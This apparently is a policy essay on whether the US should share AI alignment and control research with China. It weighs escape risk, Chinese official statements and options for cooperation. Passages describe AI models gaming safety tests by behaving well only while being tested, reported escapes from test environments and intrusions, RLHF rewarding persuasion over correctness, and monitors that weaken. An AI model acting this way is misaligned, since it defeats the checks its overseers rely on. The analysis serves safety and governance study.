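| Reckless | 90% | 0.16 | 0.36 | Calm: it now prefers to wait |

Control therefore calms opponents if the rival would have deployed its AI regardless and its promises are believable, but alarms them if lack of control was the only thing keeping the rival from deploying its AI. The numbers are invented, and in them an escape is no worse than total defeat. If an escape would kill everyone, as the pessimists expect, the laggard should want the leader to have control in more cases.

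A rival's control over its AI is less threatening if the rival is behind, since control alone would not give it a decisive advantage. Its opponents still benefit from that control, for example because its government can stop an incident, but with less fear of being conquered. While the United States stays ahead, Chinese control over Chinese AI should alarm Washington less than American control over American AI alarms Beijing. This would not hold if the lead were so short that China might overtake the United States.

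An offer of alignment research can worry the government that receives it. If American officials gave China a method that worked, Chinese leaders would learn that the United States could already rely on its own stronger AI, and that they might have less time to act than they had thought. The offer would be more reassuring if it came with a way for China to check what the United States had ordered its AI to do.

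## Whether outside help changes which kind of AI the rival gets

A state might want its rival's AI to be controllable and still have no reason to share its research, because sharing may not raise the rival's chance of keeping control. In the sharing rule, d is the amount by which help raises that chance. If d is zero, help has drawbacks and no benefit, however terrible an escape would be.

### How hard alignment is

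If alignment turns out to be easy, the rival will manage it alone. The basic methods are public and China is only about three months behind, so anything a competent laboratory can do will probably reach China without a government's permission. If no one can solve alignment, a state has only partial methods to share, and these will not give its rival control. Help changes the outcome only if the difficulty falls between these extremes, so that the rival would fail alone but succeed with assistance.

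An example with invented numbers shows how narrow that middle may be. Suppose that in 24 months the rival will have an AI capable of escaping permanently, and that the rival will switch it on even if it hasn't learned to control it. Outside help cuts the time the rival needs to learn control by a third.

| Months the rival needs alone | Months it needs with help | Result when the AI arrives after 24 months |
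|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | In control either way |
| 30 | 20 | In control only with help |
| 60 | 40 | Out of control either way |

Help changes the result only if the rival would need between 24 and 36 months without it. If every time from zero to ten years is equally likely, the chance of that is 10%, so d is 0.1. With niplav's values and a cost K of 0.02, sharing is then worthwhile only if a failure has more than about a 37% chance of destroying everyone. Help that halved the time would widen the range to between 24 and 48 months and double d.

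The example assumes that the rival will not wait. A more careful government that needed 60 months would leave its AI switched off until then, so no escape would happen even without help. Help would only let it switch the AI on 20 months sooner.

The rival also has to use the help it receives. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was far easier to jailbreak than American models. Since much of the research on resisting jailbreaks is public, the gap may be due more to a lack of effort than of knowledge, in which case more research would not close it. If the rival had only a 50% chance of applying the help, d in the example would fall to 0.05, and the 37% would rise to 58%.

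Nobody yet has a complete solution to share. *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted in a September 2026 essay that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning highly advanced AI. The United States is therefore deciding whether to share partial methods without knowing which will turn out to be part of a solution.

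### Control that fails in stronger systems

Partial methods are dangerous because a method that controls one generation of AI might fail on the next, and a government that relied on it would deploy the newer system believing it was safe.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback could fail when the people who rate a model's answers can't tell good ones from bad ones. If the model designs a weapon or writes a million lines of code, the raters may prefer a convincing answer to a correct one, and training then rewards the model for convincing them. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, that this kind of training will probably not work for superintelligence and that the world urgently needs new approaches.

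According to Guancha, Pachocki also expects one method of monitoring to weaken. Researchers can learn a lot about a model by reading the private reasoning it writes before it answers, as long as nothing else interferes with that reasoning. This reasoning is becoming hard to keep separate because newer models mix it with calls to outside tools, conversations with different people and work shared with thousands of other AI agents.

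Testing the new system before deploying it would give only limited assurance that it is controllable. Suppose a government thinks its method for controlling a new AI has a 50% chance of working. The AI always passes the test if the method works, but it also passes 60% of the time if the method has failed, because it recognises the test and behaves well until the test ends. After a pass, the chance that the method works is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63%. If the government took the pass as proof and deployed the AI, there would be a more than one-in-three chance that the AI was uncontrollable.

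False confidence can even make d negative. Suppose that without help, a rival has a 30% chance of deploying its new AI, and the AI has a 60% chance of escaping if deployed, so the overall chance of escape is 18%. A borrowed method cuts the chance of escape after deployment from 60% to 30%, but the reassured rival is now 90% likely to deploy, and the overall chance of escape rises to 27%. The method lowers the overall chance of escape only if it cuts the risk of each deployment by a larger factor than it raises the chance of deployment.

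The helping state can also deceive itself in this way, but its researchers saw the experiments that went wrong. A rival that receives a finished method without a record of its failures has less reason to doubt it. An offer of help should therefore include the negative results, which laboratories publish less often than their successes.

### How much Beijing wants control

A government that wants controllable AI for its own reasons is more likely to use outside help, and also more likely to achieve control without it. On July 17, 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, takes its title from that comparison.

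In Chinese policy, "controllable" covers much more than AI that accepts correction. The risks in the Qiushi commentary include biased algorithms, privacy violations and people seeing only one point of view. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026), a People's Daily article on building a safe and controllable AI system, lists loss of control alongside invented facts, deepfakes and misuse of data. Zhang, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wants close monitoring of high-risk systems, auditable records, and people ready to step in.

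Chinese regulators have also planned for AI that escapes. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), traces the idea through official documents:

- In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, stated that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control.
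- A year later, the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.
- In May 2026, joint guidelines on AI agents required developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

On November 16, 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the official journal Qiushi published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid increase in AI's abilities, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post). Some Chinese readers understand the term more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". According to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, no Chinese publication of such standing had warned of existential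 risk so strongly before. The article does not recommend a slowdown, and it may express only the journal's opinion, not a change in policy.

The political scientist Victor Shih offers a reason to take such warnings seriously. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a party intent on holding power will guard against rogue AI, because it would compete with the party for power. The party could place officials in the relevant agencies and companies to watch for systems that stop accepting correction. By his argument, the more Chinese leaders care about keeping power, the more careful they should be, even if they don't care about humanity.

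The party's history supports this view of its motives. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes *shehui guanli*, or "managing society", which treats society as inherently unstable. After the collapse of the Soviet Union and the protests of 1989, Chinese leaders concluded that they had to detect grievances early. Louis Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) similarly presents China's part in the AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve party control.

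However, the motive that would make the party careful with a rogue AI would also make an obedient AI dangerous in its hands, because a government that sees every grievance as a threat has more use for AI that reads everyone's messages. Shih's argument is therefore a reason to think an AI is less likely to escape in China than it seems, but it is no reason to think well of Chinese AI that works as intended.

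The case for sharing research is also weaker if the party would keep an untrustworthy AI switched off, because help would then mostly enable it to use the AI. American officials similarly feared that nuclear locks would enable Pakistan to use its weapons. Help prevents an escape only if the party's caution would otherwise fail.

### How the party's caution could fail

Leaders can only act on a danger if somebody tells them about it. In 1986 some Soviet experts knew about a flaw in the Chernobyl reactor, but its operators did not. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. An official who reported that a leading company's model was misbehaving might delay a national project, embarrass a superior or get a reputation for making trouble. It would be safer for the official to fix the visible symptom and report success.

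An engineer in China would have to warn the party privately and rely on someone senior to listen. An American engineer can also go to journalists or Congress. But a warning can get lost in the American system too, and public pressure might come only after a capable AI had escaped. The party's advantage is that its leaders can stop a company immediately once they believe a warning.

Competition also threatens caution. *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (China Military Online, 2026), an article from the Chinese army's newspaper, argues that a force that falls half a beat behind in AI will find it hard to catch up. It compares preparing for war fought with AI to a quiz question that the fastest contestant gets to answer. It also criticizes some units for receiving new equipment but planning operations by old habits. A commander who read this would conclude that hesitation is a fault, although those habits might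 include checking what a machine recommends.

In *构建系统完善的人工智能治理体系*, a proposal for AI governance in the party newspaper Study Times, Liu Wenqiang (2026) gives another reason to expect speed. Liu, the party secretary of a government institute for the information industry, writes that safety mechanisms let people use AI more widely by limiting what it may do, and that they do not slow models down. He wants people to keep the final decision where lives or the public interest are at stake, but warns against restricting machines because of an imagined loss of control.

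Liu's view of safety is close to the argument that alignment is an advantage. It suggests that Chinese institutions would treat better control as permission to deploy more AI, which makes false confidence dangerous. Western laboratories behave in much the same way.

According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies have begun to take artificial general intelligence seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they might guard against a misbehaving agent but still be unprepared for an AI that could outwit them.

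Some decisions suggest that Beijing will accept slower AI progress to pursue other goals. It has turned away Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington had cleared for sale, and it has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. But neither decision was about loss of control, and protecting the domestic chip industry may speed up AI progress later.

These pressures will matter more if an AI misbehaves openly several times before it becomes dangerous, because Chinese leaders will eventually hear about it and Shih's argument should hold. If the first clear sign is the AI's escape, their desire to prevent it will make little difference.

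### The same choice seen from China

Chinese officials worry about both controllable and uncontrollable American AI. In an essay published on September 13, 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger the computer systems China depends on most. An AI that fully obeyed an American general would pose such a risk. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that the essay listed six main risks from AI, including the threat to the security of the political regime.

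Two months earlier, Qiushi's website had published an article on the other danger, losing control of AI. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?*), Zhong Yan (2026) discusses the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Zhong cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people lose control of AI completely, notes that the researcher Yann LeCun thinks such fears are exaggerated, and concludes that the risk is real. Zhong blames the American preference for markets over safety but does not explain why China's approach would work better. The following month, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

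None of this shows which danger Beijing considers worse. Under the rule that a state should prefer a rival's AI to be controllable if the chance of a failure destroying everyone exceeds the state's enmity, China's leaders and public could reach different answers. Suppose a failure of American control had a 60% chance of destroying everyone. A leader who expected an American victory to end party rule might have an enmity of 0.8 and so prefer the American AI to be uncontrollable, while a citizen with an enmity of 0.3 would prefer it to be controllable.

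A state's lead in AI could be dangerous for everyone. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on Chinese AI, guest Sihao Huang imagined a Chinese decision-maker who thinks American AI will give the United States permanent dominance and considers a nuclear strike to prevent it. Showing that the AI was aligned would not reassure such a person.

Zeng comes closest to addressing the choice directly. He told People's Daily that building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for all humanity would. He said it would be better to slow down a little and get the safety right than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. This puts the danger of uncontrolled AI, whoever builds it, ahead of the contest between countries. The state-run China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the headline "Better slow than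 sorry" and noted that the views were not necessarily its own.

Chinese officials have been less receptive when Americans suggest slowing down. In September 2026, after American AI leaders called for a more gradual pace, the state newspaper Global Times attacked Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing sees the American warnings as fearmongering. She thinks it worries more immediately about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue AI.

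The suspicion that safety is a cover for containing China has some basis. Anthropic, for example, supports safety talks with China but also wants tighter limits on the chips China can buy. A Chinese reader can easily conclude that the talks are meant to preserve the American lead. A slowdown by both countries would also preserve that lead, because China would lose its chance to catch up. But a company could sincerely fear AI escaping human control and also want its country to win, so wanting to win does not show that the fear is insincere.

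China could do less than the United States by sharing research, since Americans write most AI safety papers, but it has more influence over the pace of AI development. An American government that believed China was three months behind would find it hard to stop for six months. A Chinese commitment to slow down would make stopping easier if inspectors could check it. In the earlier example, giving the rival 12 more months before its dangerous AI arrived would help as much as cutting its research time by a third. Either change would let a country that needed between 24 and 36 months control its AI.

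Both sides have found some common ground. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. Tsinghua's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes a statement that Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed in London in April 2026. The scientists warned that groups with limited technical skill might be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year. Both governments can agree that such groups are a threat without first agreeing on whether they fear each other's AI more when it is controllable.

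### Research that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of AI safety research two rivals could work on together at acceptable risk. They identified four ways cooperation could backfire. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere. It could help the rival more than one's own side, which matters most to the country in the lead. It could reveal secrets about other strategic technology. It could also give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

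They then applied these risks to four areas:

| Area | What rivals might do together | Main risks | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check claims about a model, its training or a data centre | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, and a hidden backdoor could fake compliance | Lower |
| Protocols | Agree on safety procedures and on how to report incidents | States may write standards to suit themselves | Lower |
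| Infrastructure | Share computers and research software | A partner could tamper with them or use them to build stronger AI | Higher |
| Evaluations | Develop tests of what models can do | Tests may reveal how to get more out of a model, or require access to it | Higher |

Verification did well because it can be limited to facts that both sides already know. Confirming that a rival trained its model on the data it claimed to have used reveals nothing new, unlike finding out what data it used. Similarly, a device that proves how much computing power went into a model does not help anyone build a better model. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed over each other's territory, but observers could use only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

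Each side is also more likely to trust a verification device that it helped to design, but one side could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. They admit that some techniques could still reveal unknown properties of a model, and that methods for proving how complex AI systems will behave are badly underdeveloped.

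Protocols did well because they mostly record what both sides already know. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, would make clear what to report through the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. Governments try to skew standards in their favor, but Bucknall and colleagues consider Chinese abuse of the process an exception. In People's Daily, Zhang also supports cooperation on standards, risk assessment, safety testing and emergency response, provided it protects China's national security and development interests.

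Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best performance out of a model. When researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers, they had both a better test and a better model. A precise test of whether an AI can do something dangerous also gives a weapons programme a target. Bucknall and colleagues make exceptions for tests of less sensitive abilities and for work on making tests more reliable.

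According to their results, the kinds of cooperation that are safest for the helping state also do the least to directly help the rival control its AI. None of the four areas consists of methods for training an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. Verification could still have a large indirect effect by letting the two countries agree on a slower pace, which would give both more time to solve alignment.

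The rival also has to trust the help. A Chinese laboratory that received alignment software from the American government would wonder whether it contained a backdoor. A published method that Chinese researchers could test and rebuild themselves would be easier to accept, but it would be available to everyone.

### Reducing escapes without adding obedience

Ideally, outside help would stop a rival's AI from acting on its own without making it better at carrying out orders. No method fully achieves this, but some come closer than others.

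| Research | Effect on escapes | Effect on obedience | Drawback for the helping state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights and test environments | Makes it harder for an AI to copy itself elsewhere | Little | Also protects the rival's AI from spying and sabotage |
| Monitoring and shutdown tools | Limits the damage if someone acts in time | Little directly | Generals may use an AI more if they can stop it |
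| Tests for the ability to escape | Show which models need strict isolation | Little | May show the rival how to build such a model |
| Experiments in which alignment methods fail | Reduce false confidence | None | The rival may suspect a trick |
| Training to follow instructions reliably | Reduces attacks that nobody ordered | Large | Makes the AI a better weapon |

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share techniques that reliably stop an AI from copying or improving itself without human approval, if these reduce global risk and reveal no sensitive information. They also think rivals could jointly develop standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own security arrangements secret. Such standards are usually meant to stop human thieves, but the same barriers would slow an AI that tried to copy itself to another country.

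A less obvious drawback of monitoring is that a good monitor might persuade a government to deploy an AI it would otherwise keep switched off, because an AI that people can watch and switch off is safer to use. The monitor would still be less useful to an aggressor than better training, because it can stop a wayward drone but can't make the drone hit the right target. Bucknall and colleagues judge that jointly evaluating monitoring systems is less risky than jointly evaluating the models themselves.

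Zeng thinks the safest superintelligence would develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism instead of depending on rules people impose. If such an AI were possible, a state could share the method for building it with a hostile government without worrying that this would strengthen the secret police, since an AI with good morals would refuse to help them.

The party is unlikely to accept an AI that could refuse its orders on moral grounds. It would consider such an AI uncontrollable, even if the rest of the world felt safer. The title of Wen's (2026) Qiushi commentary, *让技术永远成为人的工具*, means "let technology always remain a human tool", and Liu also insists that AI is still a tool. Most other governments, including the American one, would probably object for the same reason.

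Experiments that show alignment methods failing have the best balance of effects, because they make a rival more careful without making its AI more obedient. They are also easy to share, and the helping state gives up only the advantage of its rival's ignorance of the danger. If the rival then holds back an AI that would have escaped, d rises without any transfer of control techniques.

A warning from an opponent looks like an attempt to slow the rival down, as the Global Times's reaction to Anthropic showed. Evidence that the rival can check for itself avoids much of this problem. American researchers could run their experiments on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, and publish the instructions so that a laboratory in Beijing could use its own computers to repeat any failure they found.
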